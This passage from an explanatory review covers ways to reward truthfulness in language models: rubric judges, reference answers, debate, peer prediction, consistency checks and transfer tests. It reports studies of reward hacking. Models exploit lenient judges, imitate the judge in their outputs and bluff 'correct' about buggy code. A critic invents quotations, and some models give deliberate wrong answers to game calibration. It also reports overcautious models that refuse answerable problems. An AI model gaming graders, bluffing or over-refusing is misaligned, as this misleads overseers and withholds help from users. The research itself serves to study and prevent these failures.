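*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study also from Scale AI, tested how much of such gains holds up under independent grading. The researchers trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and had three leading models regrade the answers. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three regraders rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.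 With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

GPT-4o-mini had looked adequate as a grader before the model was trained. On the untrained model's medical answers, it wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If the answers truly met 30% of the criteria, these error rates give a reward gap of about 0.63, nearly the same as that of DeepFact-Eval, the best document checker compared earlier. But GPT-4o-mini's errors followed a pattern. It credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim, and training produced more answers like these.

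The rubrics were incomplete, so a stronger judge didn't solve the problem. The three regraders compared the model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with that judge. They preferred the later answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier ones on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

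About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to avoiding faults or getting facts right. A rubric writer can easily add "mentions the early repayment charge" but can't list every false thing an assistant might say about a mortgage. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the models with different weights, so they haven't shown that this imbalance caused the decline. Still, a developer who cares about truth should probably use a rubric for what an answer covers and check each of its claims separately. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a related mixture of checkable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, which did better than either alone.

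Models can also earn marks by claiming that their answers are correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded such answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. This makes errors easier to find, because a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the answer. At one stage of training, all eight answers to a question got full marks in 41.2% of cases. The rubric gave the model nothing to learn from in those cases, because the usual training methods compare answers with one another.

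*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for these problems during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers as the training judge. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to match the training judge's preferences, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

### Reference answers

A reference answer can also supply the reward directly, without a judge. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called VeriFree. After the model writes out its reasoning, VeriFree calculates how likely the model is to give the reference answer next, and training makes that answer more likely.

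Suppose the reference answer is "£1,169". The model would write this 60% of the time after one piece of reasoning and 5% of the time after another, so the two pieces get rewards of 0.60 and 0.05. A program that compared sampled answers with the reference answer would give the same rewards on average, but it would need many samples. Zhou and colleagues report that VeriFree matched or outperformed training with a model-based verifier on several tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge.

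The two methods agree only if there is a single correct wording. "£1,169.18 a month" is also right, but VeriFree would give no credit for it. VeriFree removes the need to compare answers, but someone still has to find out what is true to supply the reference answer. For the claim that fixing will leave the borrower better off over 25 years, the closest thing to a reference answer would be a financial adviser's recommendation. A model trained on that would learn to agree with the adviser, much as it would in imitation training.

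### Ranking answers in a tournament

A judge may find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. *Tournament Style RL* starts with a small, ranked set of reference answers of varying quality. During training, a model judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the new answer wins. An answer that beats six out of eight references scores 0.75. The references stay the same throughout, which keeps the scoring stable. The method did better than existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the results blind agreed.

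Ranking answers by reader preference suits stories and jokes, because what readers prefer is close to what the developer wants. It can't show that an answer is true. If every reference answer repeats the hoax that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster, the best-written version of it still ranks first.

Comparing answers may even make a judge easier to fool. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind in which a model learned to exploit a judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The experiment compared pairs of new solutions, so a tournament that uses fixed references might do better, although fixed references wouldn't stop a judge from preferring confident prose.

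### Looking for contradictions

A consistency check compares a model's answers with one another, so it works even if nobody knows the truth. Suppose that in three separate conversations the assistant gives a 50% chance that Bank Rate will be lower in a year, a 30% chance that it will be the same, and a 40% chance that it will be higher. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 120%, so we can tell before the year is over that at least one must be wrong.

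Subtracting 6.7 percentage points from each forecast brings the total to 100%. The table shows the Brier score for each possible outcome, summed over the three forecasts. Lower scores are better.

| What happens to Bank Rate | Original forecasts (50%, 30%, 40%) | Corrected forecasts (43.3%, 23.3%, 33.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| The same | 0.900 | 0.887 |
| Higher | 0.700 | 0.687 |

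The corrected forecasts score 0.013 better whatever the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses this kind of guaranteed gain to measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is.

The paper also covers conditional forecasts. Suppose the assistant gives a 50% chance that Bank Rate will rise, a 60% chance that house prices will fall if it does, and a 40% chance that both will happen. The last figure should be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. By the paper's formulas, using natural logarithms, forecasts of about 53%, 65% and 35% would beat the originals by 0.011 on the logarithmic score whatever happens.

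These checks need only a program and the model's own answers, and they also work on counterfactuals. For example, an assistant's answers to two borrowers contradict each other if one answer is that the energy shock added two points to Bank Rate's peak of 5.25%, and the other is that the rate would have reached 5% without the shock. The first answer implies a peak of 3.25% without it.

Checking for contradictions can catch some false answers, but it misses false answers that are consistent with each other. For example, forecasts of 80%, 10% and 10% for three possible interest rate outcomes add up to 100%, but so do forecasts of 10%, 10% and 80%. A model could always pass this check by giving each outcome a one-third chance, without using any information about interest rates. A developer should therefore combine a penalty for contradictions with a reward for something else.

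### Peer prediction and the truth serum

If nobody can check an answer, it may still be possible to reward people for saying what they really think. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT published a method for doing this in surveys, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted:

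*answer score = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)*

The average here is a geometric mean, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose we ask 100 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Sixty say yes and forty say no, but on average they predicted 75 yes and 25 no. With natural logarithms, "yes" scores log(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −0.22, and "no" scores log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47. "No" scores higher because people who know the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get the question wrong, while people who think it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

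The method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who holds a view usually expects it to be more common than other people predict, and so expects the best score from reporting it. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest. His proof assumes many respondents who all start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed.

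The scoring doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a developer could use it on questions that never resolve. For example, the developer could pay economists according to their scores for saying whether Bank Rate would have stayed below 4% without the energy shock. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the serum in a survey of over 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices. The psychologists admitted to more of these practices when their scores determined a donation to charity.

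The method rewards sincere beliefs, which may be false. If nobody in the survey had heard of Harrisburg, all 100 people would say yes and predict that everyone else would too. The false answer would score log(1), or zero, and the method would have no better answer to select.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a related method to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, both before and after reading another model's answer. The answer that the expert read earns

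*score = log(probability after reading it) − log(probability before reading it)*

If the probability rises from 10% to 40%, the score is log(4), or about 1.39. The idea is that a model that can solve a problem can often help predict others' mistakes, while a model that is guessing reveals less.

To test this, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than asking a judge with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers. An ordinary judge was worse than chance at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times the size of the expert. It took 20 to 80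 hours of GPU time for about 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge.

However, only one of the four copies of Llama that supplied answers was told to deceive, so its answers were compared mostly with honest attempts. The mathematical guarantees also cover only a participant who lies alone. Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied group can make up for differences in starting beliefs, but copies of one model are not varied. If they all repeat the same myth, each copy's false answer helps the expert predict the others' answers, and the myth can score higher than the truth.

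*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) combines consistency with mutual prediction. A model labels a set of claims, and a program changes any labels that contradict each other. The program then divides the claims into groups, and the model learns from all but one group and relabels the one left out. The developer repeats this several times for every group to get labels that fit together, then trains the model on them.

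*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that methods of this family have matched training on true labels. It also shows that they succeed when the model's initial beliefs are close to the process that generated the data. A misconception the model learned from its training text breaks this condition. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods that work without human labels or learn only from easier questions. All of them did worse when some feature other than truth stood out in the data, and they were often overconfident on questions about values. Without true labels, a developer might not notice such failures.

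### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge, who may know less than either, decides who is right. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed training models this way. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that the best strategy is to tell the truth.

Suppose one model reports that a database of a million records contains 412,000 errors, and a second model disputes this. The judge can't read a million records, but can ask the first model for the number of errors in each half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the second model picks that half. After 20 rounds of halving, the dispute is about a single record, which the judge can read.

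In theory, long debates let a judge settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The 2018 paper describes this as only an analogy and practical training as unlikely to get that far. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge may need to inspect only a tiny part of the debate, whose length grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

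These results assume that the honest debater can find the error. In a long argument, both debaters may know that there is a mistake without being able to locate it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate that is meant to avoid this. Honesty might also take too much computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which an honest debater with modest computing power can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The judge can also make mistakes. In the database example, a wrong verdict on one record would decide the entire count, and Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a few wrong verdicts can make a model learn something very inaccurate.

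Debate seems to help people judge claims more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 people as judges across five experiments. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single model arguing for one side made no significant difference. Among groups of judges deciding by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

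Those judges would still be a noisy source of rewards. If a judge is right 57.6% of the time about both true and false claims, the reward gap is only 0.15. The gap would be 0.31 for the weighted votes.

Results with models as judges are less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that drop could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. Its experiments covered five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, one copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, another copy criticised it, and the weaker model judged. In three pairs, the judges were 7 to 16 points better than when they heard only the proposer, and they passed fewer wrong answers. In the other two, debate made no clear difference. Debate helped only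 when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test both conditions with little effort before using debate.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two models work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. This approach did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones, so cooperation may be worth trying first when the judge is weak.

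The most direct evidence on training comes from a mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A model solved problems, a copy of it criticised the solutions, and a weaker model voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
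|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, while without a critic it fell as training went on. Less than a third of the way through training without a critic, the solver was writing comments that imitated the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions. Avoiding this decline matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

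The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply partly offset the damage.

Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, so none of this shows how well debate would work on questions without known answers. One debater could point out that the assistant's mortgage advice ignores the early repayment charge, but neither debater knows what Bank Rate will be in 2045. If both are copies of the same model, they may also share a false belief that neither will question.

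### Auditing the choice

Before relying on a substitute, a developer can test it on a few hundred claims that specialists have checked. Expert checks in DeepFact cost about $25 a claim, so at that rate 400 claims would cost about $10,000. If half of the claims are true, and the substitute passes 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, the estimated reward gap is 0.70, give or take about 0.07.

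The developer should repeat the audit during training, using claims that the model has newly learned to get past the substitute. A sample taken before training would have missed most of the errors Mahmoud and colleagues found.

Some claims can't be checked at all, so the audit has to use similar claims that can be. The table lists suggested starting points. Simulated hindsight means showing raters a simulated result of following the advice before they rate the advice.

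| Kind of claim | Substitute to try first | What a pass shows | How to audit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer with many possible wordings | Reference answer | The answer agrees with the key | Specialists work out a sample of the answers without seeing the key |
| Long explanation in a specialist field | Rubric based on a reference answer, plus a check of each claim | The answer covers the listed points, and the checker found no false claim | Specialists check every claim in a sample of answers |
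| Proof, program or report that takes days to check | One short critique, then a judge's verdict | The critic raised no fault that the judge accepted | Specialists fully check a sample that includes planted errors |
| Forecast for a distant date | Consistency checks | The forecasts don't contradict each other | Score the model's forecasts on questions that resolve sooner |
| Advice whose results come late | Simulated hindsight | The advice looks good in the simulated futures | Follow real users, preferably in a randomised trial |
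| Someone's private experience | Truth serum, in a survey of people with similar experiences | The answers are probably sincere | Compare a sample with private records, with permission |
| What would have happened | Consistency checks, then the truth serum with independent experts | The experts sincerely hold this view | Ask them to predict average effects that randomised trials have measured |
| What an ambiguous statement implies | Truth serum with informed readers | Those readers understand it this way | For claims about intent, compare older readings with transcripts published later |
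| Taste or values | Tournament | The judge prefers this answer to most of the references | Have people compare answers blind, which tests the judge's taste but not whether a value judgment is true |

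## Whether truthfulness trained on checkable claims carries over to the rest

If training a model only on easily checked claims also made it more truthful about other claims, developers could do without most substitutes for an easy check. For example, a mortgage assistant rewarded for accurate answers about monthly payments and today's Bank Rate would also become more honest about whether fixing the rate saves money over 25 years.

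### Two predictions

The argument for expecting truthfulness to carry over is that a few general habits help with almost any question. A model will get more reward on questions with known answers if it redoes a sum before answering, detects that a figure is missing, or detects its own uncertainty. These habits aren't specific to mathematics or to looking things up, so training should strengthen them everywhere. Learning separate habits for unchecked questions would take extra training that no reward encourages.

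The pessimistic argument is that training reinforces whatever answers the verifier accepts. If the verifier sometimes accepts a confident guess but never accepts "I don't know", the model learns to guess. When its answers aren't checked, training does not penalize false claims that sound right.

Suppose the borrower asks how much fixing will save over 25 years. If the hopeful argument is right, we would expect the assistant to reply that nobody can know and explain what the answer depends on. If the pessimistic argument is right, we would expect it to name a figure, say £4,000, because training rewarded definite figures. The hopeful argument also predicts fewer wrong answers and better calibration when the assistant is tested on subjects absent from training. The pessimistic argument predicts improvement on the rewarded questions but at least as many errors elsewhere, made with greater confidence.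 Each argument could be right for a different kind of reward, because training that rewards admitting ignorance teaches a different habit from training that doesn't.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 20% sure of an answer earns 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, and "I don't know" is the better choice. With a penalty of λ for errors, guessing pays only when

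*confidence > λ ÷ (1 + λ)*

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. Kalai and colleagues made this argument about language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Bottman and Oblomkov point out in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) that C. K. Chow published the same rule in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to answer.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with a simpler reward that treats "I don't know" as wrong. Under the simpler reward, a guess scores better than "I don't know" if it is right and no worse if it is wrong, and "I don't know" answers soon almost disappeared.

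When given search results, Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers to 18.8% of questions after training on the three-valued reward and 47.7% after training on the simpler one, averaged over four sets of questions. Training on the three-valued reward also led to fewer right answers, 44.4% instead of 52.2%. The researchers' truthfulness score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 21.1 points higher with the three-valued reward, but some improvement was to be expected because the score and the reward value answers in the same way.

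How often the model declines to answer depends on the reward for declining. On questions from the dataset it trained on, Llama said "I don't know" 15% of the time when the reward for doing so was −0.5, 24% when it was 0 and 34% when it was 0.5. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that a moderate reward for declining can reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

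Too large a penalty for wrong answers can stop a model from answering at all. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model that got about 70% of school maths problems right when it answered. Judging by the ratios they publish, it kept answering with a penalty of about 3. With a penalty of about 9, it ended up declining nearly every problem, including those it could solve.

### When the reward pays for a bluff

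A penalty for errors works only if the verifier can recognise an error. Some verifiers can confirm only one answer to a yes-or-no question. Software tests, for example, can confirm that a program has a bug but not that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov studied what happens when training rewards the answer that nobody confirms.

The models read a short Python function and answered either "correct" or "buggy". If they answered "buggy", they also had to give an input that made the function fail. This answer earned a reward of r if a program confirmed the failure, and 0 otherwise. "Correct" always earned b, so a model could bluff about a buggy function and still be rewarded.

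If a model finds a working input in a share p of its attempts, an honest attempt earns p × r on average. Training should therefore favour honesty when

*p × r ÷ b > 1*

One of the coding models started with p = 0.735. If b and r are both 1, an honest attempt earns 0.735 and a bluff earns 1, so training makes bluffing more common. If b stays at 1, r has to be above 1.36 for an honest attempt to earn more than a bluff.

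The researchers tested this rule in seven conditions. Two used coding models, one used the maths problems, and four used a logic task in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Honesty never ended in collapse when the ratio was above 1. In six of the conditions, they found a ratio below 1 at which honesty collapsed in every run.

When the ratio was just below 1, the result depended on whether the model could improve. In one version of the logic task, at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell early in training in all four runs and then recovered to 68–85%, because the models got better at honest attempts before bluffing took over. In four comparison runs, honest attempts were rewarded at random, as often as in the first four runs at the start, but improving did not raise the rate. Honesty collapsed in all four. This suggests starting with a high reward for honest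 attempts and lowering it once the model has improved. On a harder version of the task, three models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level where models trained without the high-reward phase fell to 4–15%.

Rewarding one verdict too heavily also did harm. At a ratio of 3, the two coding models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

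The models that ended up bluffing still had the information they needed. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activity on the logic task. In ten models that had collapsed, its scores still ranked true and false conclusions in nearly the right order, although its original cut-off no longer separated them well.

All of these models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and each coding result comes from a single run. The same incentive could still arise with factual claims if a developer marks an answer wrong only when a document contradicts it. A model would then be rewarded for inventing details that no document mentions, as reliably as for answering "correct" about a buggy function.

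### Other questions of the same kind

Most of these experiments concern bluffing on the task that earned the reward, but one run also covers a related task. The researchers trained a coding model on buggy functions only. After ten steps, it recognised 92% of new buggy functions. Before training, it had recognised 80% of correct functions as correct, but after thirty steps it called all of them buggy. It seems to have learned to prefer the word "buggy" rather than to inspect functions more carefully.

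*TruthRL* offers more encouraging evidence. It trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on three other sets for which they had received no reward. The table shows Llama's results without search, with the three other sets averaged.

| Reward | Wrong, training set's test questions | Wrong, other sets | Right, other sets | Right when it answered, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
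| None (untrained model) | 44.5% | 55.9% | 29.5% | 35% |
| Right or wrong | 57.2% | 65.3% | 34.7% | 35% |
| Three-valued | 16.3% | 21.9% | 28.4% | 56% |

The right-or-wrong reward made the model answer everything, and its answers were no more reliable than before. With the three-valued reward, it answered about half of the questions in the other sets and got 56% of those right. If it had declined at random, that figure would have stayed at 35%, so the model had become better at declining questions it would have got wrong. This carried over almost completely, with wrong answers falling by 63% on the set it trained on and 61% on the others.

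*CalibraRL* (2026) reports a similar but less consistent result. Each of its models trained on one of three question sets and then answered all three. For two of the three training sets, the habit of declining when unsure carried over to both other sets. All three sets contain questions with known answers, so the questions in the other sets are still close to the training questions.

### Other subjects

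*TruthRL* describes two ways of teaching a model to say "I don't know", which had very different effects on its results in maths, a subject further from factual questions. After training on factual questions with the three-valued reward, the model got 84.6% of a set of school maths problems right, up from 83.0%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. Another model learned by imitation to write "I don't know" for factual questions that it had failed in all 256 attempts. It then said "I don't know" to 91.3% of the maths problems and got only 2.4% right. Learning to decline some questions can therefore make a model decline others that it is able to answer.

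Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, from maths to facts. They trained four models on competition maths problems with the usual reward, then gave them unanswerable questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. All four models declined less often after training, on factual questions as well as maths. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable maths problems before training and 8% after.

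The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with ones that lacked necessary information or contained contradictions, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. They gave no rewards on factual questions. The table shows how often each model declined to answer the unanswerable factual questions.

| Model | Ordinary maths training | With 10% unanswerable maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% |
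| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but every factual question in the test was unanswerable, so a model that always said "I don't know" would have scored 100%. The models did keep answering ordinary maths problems, with accuracy on most tests falling by 5 points or less, so they were not refusing indiscriminately in maths. However, the imitation-trained model in *TruthRL* shows that a model can behave sensibly in one subject and refuse almost everything in another. Including a few hundred answerable factual questions would have shown whether the models refused those too.

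Shi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models make things up more often than other models. The comparison is suggestive, but reasoning models differ from other models in much more than the rewards used to train them.

Saying "I don't know" is a crude way to express doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and used the reward

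*reward = c − (q − c)²*

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The last part is the Brier score. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if it says 20%, and −0.6 if it claims to be certain.

The choice of score matters because a model can be well calibrated by deliberately giving wrong answers and saying that they are wrong. Under this formula, a deliberate mistake earns 0, less than the 0.04 for an honest guess. With the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, the mistake would still earn 0, but the honest guess would earn −0.30. A reward for calibration with nothing added for correct answers would also encourage deliberate mistakes. Something like this may have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). After training with a Brier-score reward,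 a model with 4 billion parameters had a calibration error of only 0.006 but got just 0.13% of the maths problems right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with paragraphs to read. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested the model on six other question sets covering trivia, common sense, science and maths. The last column shows how often the model gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one; chance is 50%.

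| Training | Calibration error, trained questions | Calibration error, other sets | Accuracy, other sets | Right answer ranked above wrong, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 53.3% | 54% |
| Right or wrong | 0.37 | 0.46 | 53.9% | 50% |
| Right or wrong, plus a separate model that rates confidence | 0.07 | 0.24 | 53.9% | 58% |
| Reward with the Brier score | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 68% |

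Training with the ordinary reward improved calibration on the questions it covered and worsened it elsewhere, as the pessimistic argument implies. Training with the new reward improved calibration on both kinds of question. A separate confidence model did nearly as well on calibration error, so much of that gain doesn't require the model to reason about its own doubts. The model trained with the new reward was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though still far from reliable.

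Training on maths gave a similar pattern. On factual and science questions, the ordinary reward slightly worsened the model's average Brier score, from 0.46 to 0.49. Damani and colleagues report that their reward matched or beat the alternatives on calibration for these questions. One version that began with some imitation training had the best calibration but lost a lot of accuracy.

A forecaster can also have a low calibration error without much skill, like the one who gave all 100 cardinals the same chance. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an AI agent to state its chance of success at each step of a task. Its calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the reward. Much of the improvement came from a drop in the agent's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that succeeded. An agent that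 has learned only to give estimates of about 10% will greatly underestimate its chances on an easier task. The agent also got better at telling likely successes from likely failures early in a task, but by much less.

### Open-ended conversation

Most requests to an assistant have no single right answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying both the prompts and the reward. They trained some copies on maths, using a program to check the final answer, and others on chat prompts, using a reward model that predicts how much people would like an answer without comparing it to a reference answer.

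| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 71.6% | 58.5% |
| Maths, checked answers | 29.9% | 79.8% | 82.9% |
| Questions from many fields, checked answers | 35.1% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

Skills carried over well between subjects with checkable answers. Maths training raised the programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but only 45% as much as chat training did. Checking answers in more fields helped only a little more.

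AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge, here another language model, prefers an answer to one from a reference model, not whether the answer is true. A model could score higher by writing more clearly or by telling people what they want to hear. So the chat-trained model's 61.2% and the maths-trained model's 29.9% are not evidence that the chat-trained model was more truthful, or that maths training failed to make a model more honest.

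The study's closest measure of factual accuracy outside maths is GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Rewarding correct maths didn't raise the model's score on this test, which was 43.4% both before and after training. The model trained on checked answers from many fields scored 38.9%, and the chat-trained model scored 49.0%. The test has only 198 questions, so differences of five or six points could easily be due to chance.

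### Measuring transfer to claims that nobody can check

In all the tests above, somebody knew the right answers or knew that there weren't any. A researcher would need to know what Bank Rate would have been without the energy shock to find out whether training made the assistant more truthful about it. Nobody can check that, so the claim can't be used in training, and researchers can't directly measure whether truthfulness carries over to it.

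Asking people to judge the answers doesn't solve this, since training can change which errors remain. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. In one model, a reward for accuracy removed 58% of the errors that people easily notice, but only 36% of those they tend to miss. Ten participants then caught 70% of the errors in descriptions the model wrote before training and 60% of those in descriptions it wrote afterwards. The study is small, so part of the difference could be luck. The drop can also be explained without deception, because if training removes the obvious mistakes first, people will catch a smaller share of those that are left. A reward that penalised hard-to-spot errors more heavily raised the share that people caught to 77%.

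A developer can get around this problem by choosing some kinds of claim that could be checked, giving no reward for them, and scoring the model on them before and after training. Bottman and Oblomkov did this within their task. They had hidden tests that could have exposed every false "correct", but they left those tests out of the reward.

A developer who wants to learn about distant claims should hide whole kinds of claim. If training covers half of the questions about interest rates, the other half is too similar to reveal much. The developer could reward only calculations and current facts, and hide the outcomes of past forecasts, the effects that randomised trials have measured, and what central bankers said in transcripts published years later. These differ from the rewarded claims in different ways, so the results would show which kinds of difference weaken transfer. A simple measure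 is

*transfer ratio = improvement on hidden claims ÷ improvement on rewarded claims*

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, training with the Brier score in the reward reduced calibration error by 0.50 on the trained questions and by 0.19 on other questions, so the ratio of the second improvement to the first was 0.38. The ordinary reward reduced calibration error by 0.16 on the trained questions but increased it by 0.06 on the others, a ratio of about −0.38. These ratios are rough because the model started with more room to improve on the trained questions.

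The comparison also needs a control, because any further training can change how a model writes or how often it declines to answer. The developer should train another copy for just as long with random rewards, as Bottman and Oblomkov did, and count only the improvement that exceeds this copy's.

Even if the answers are well hidden, the questions may still look checkable. A model could learn to be careful with anything that resembles an exam question but not with advice. To test for this, the developer can ask about the same fact directly and in a request for advice. For example, they could ask what early repayment charge a particular mortgage carries, and separately ask whether a borrower should leave that mortgage, which depends on the charge. If the model gets the charge wrong more often when giving advice, its results on direct questions overstate how truthful its advice is.

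The other way is for the developer to ask the model, before and after training, questions whose answers aren't known yet, then store its replies and score them once the answers are known. This suits forecasts and some advice, and the developer can retire the model in the meantime because only its replies are needed. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* mentions a model trained on tens of thousands of questions written from the news. Researchers tested its calibration on questions unlike those in its training, but hadn't yet tested it with real money or in expert tournaments.

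Testing a model by waiting for the answers takes many questions as well as time. A simple comparison needs about 1,470 independent questions for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% correct. Asking both versions the same questions reduces that number.

The two methods can be checked against each other. Suppose a developer trains ten models with different rewards, ranks them by their results on hidden answers, and ranks them again a year later when their forecasts resolve. If the two rankings are similar, the hidden-answer test has some value as a surrogate for testing claims that take even longer to resolve, such as whether fixing pays off over 25 years. It would be weaker evidence about the energy shock, where the ranking can never be confirmed. There is no agreed fact to hide or wait for on whether a predictable payment is worth its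 extra cost, but the developer can still test whether the assistant gets the costs right and presents the rest as the borrower's choice.
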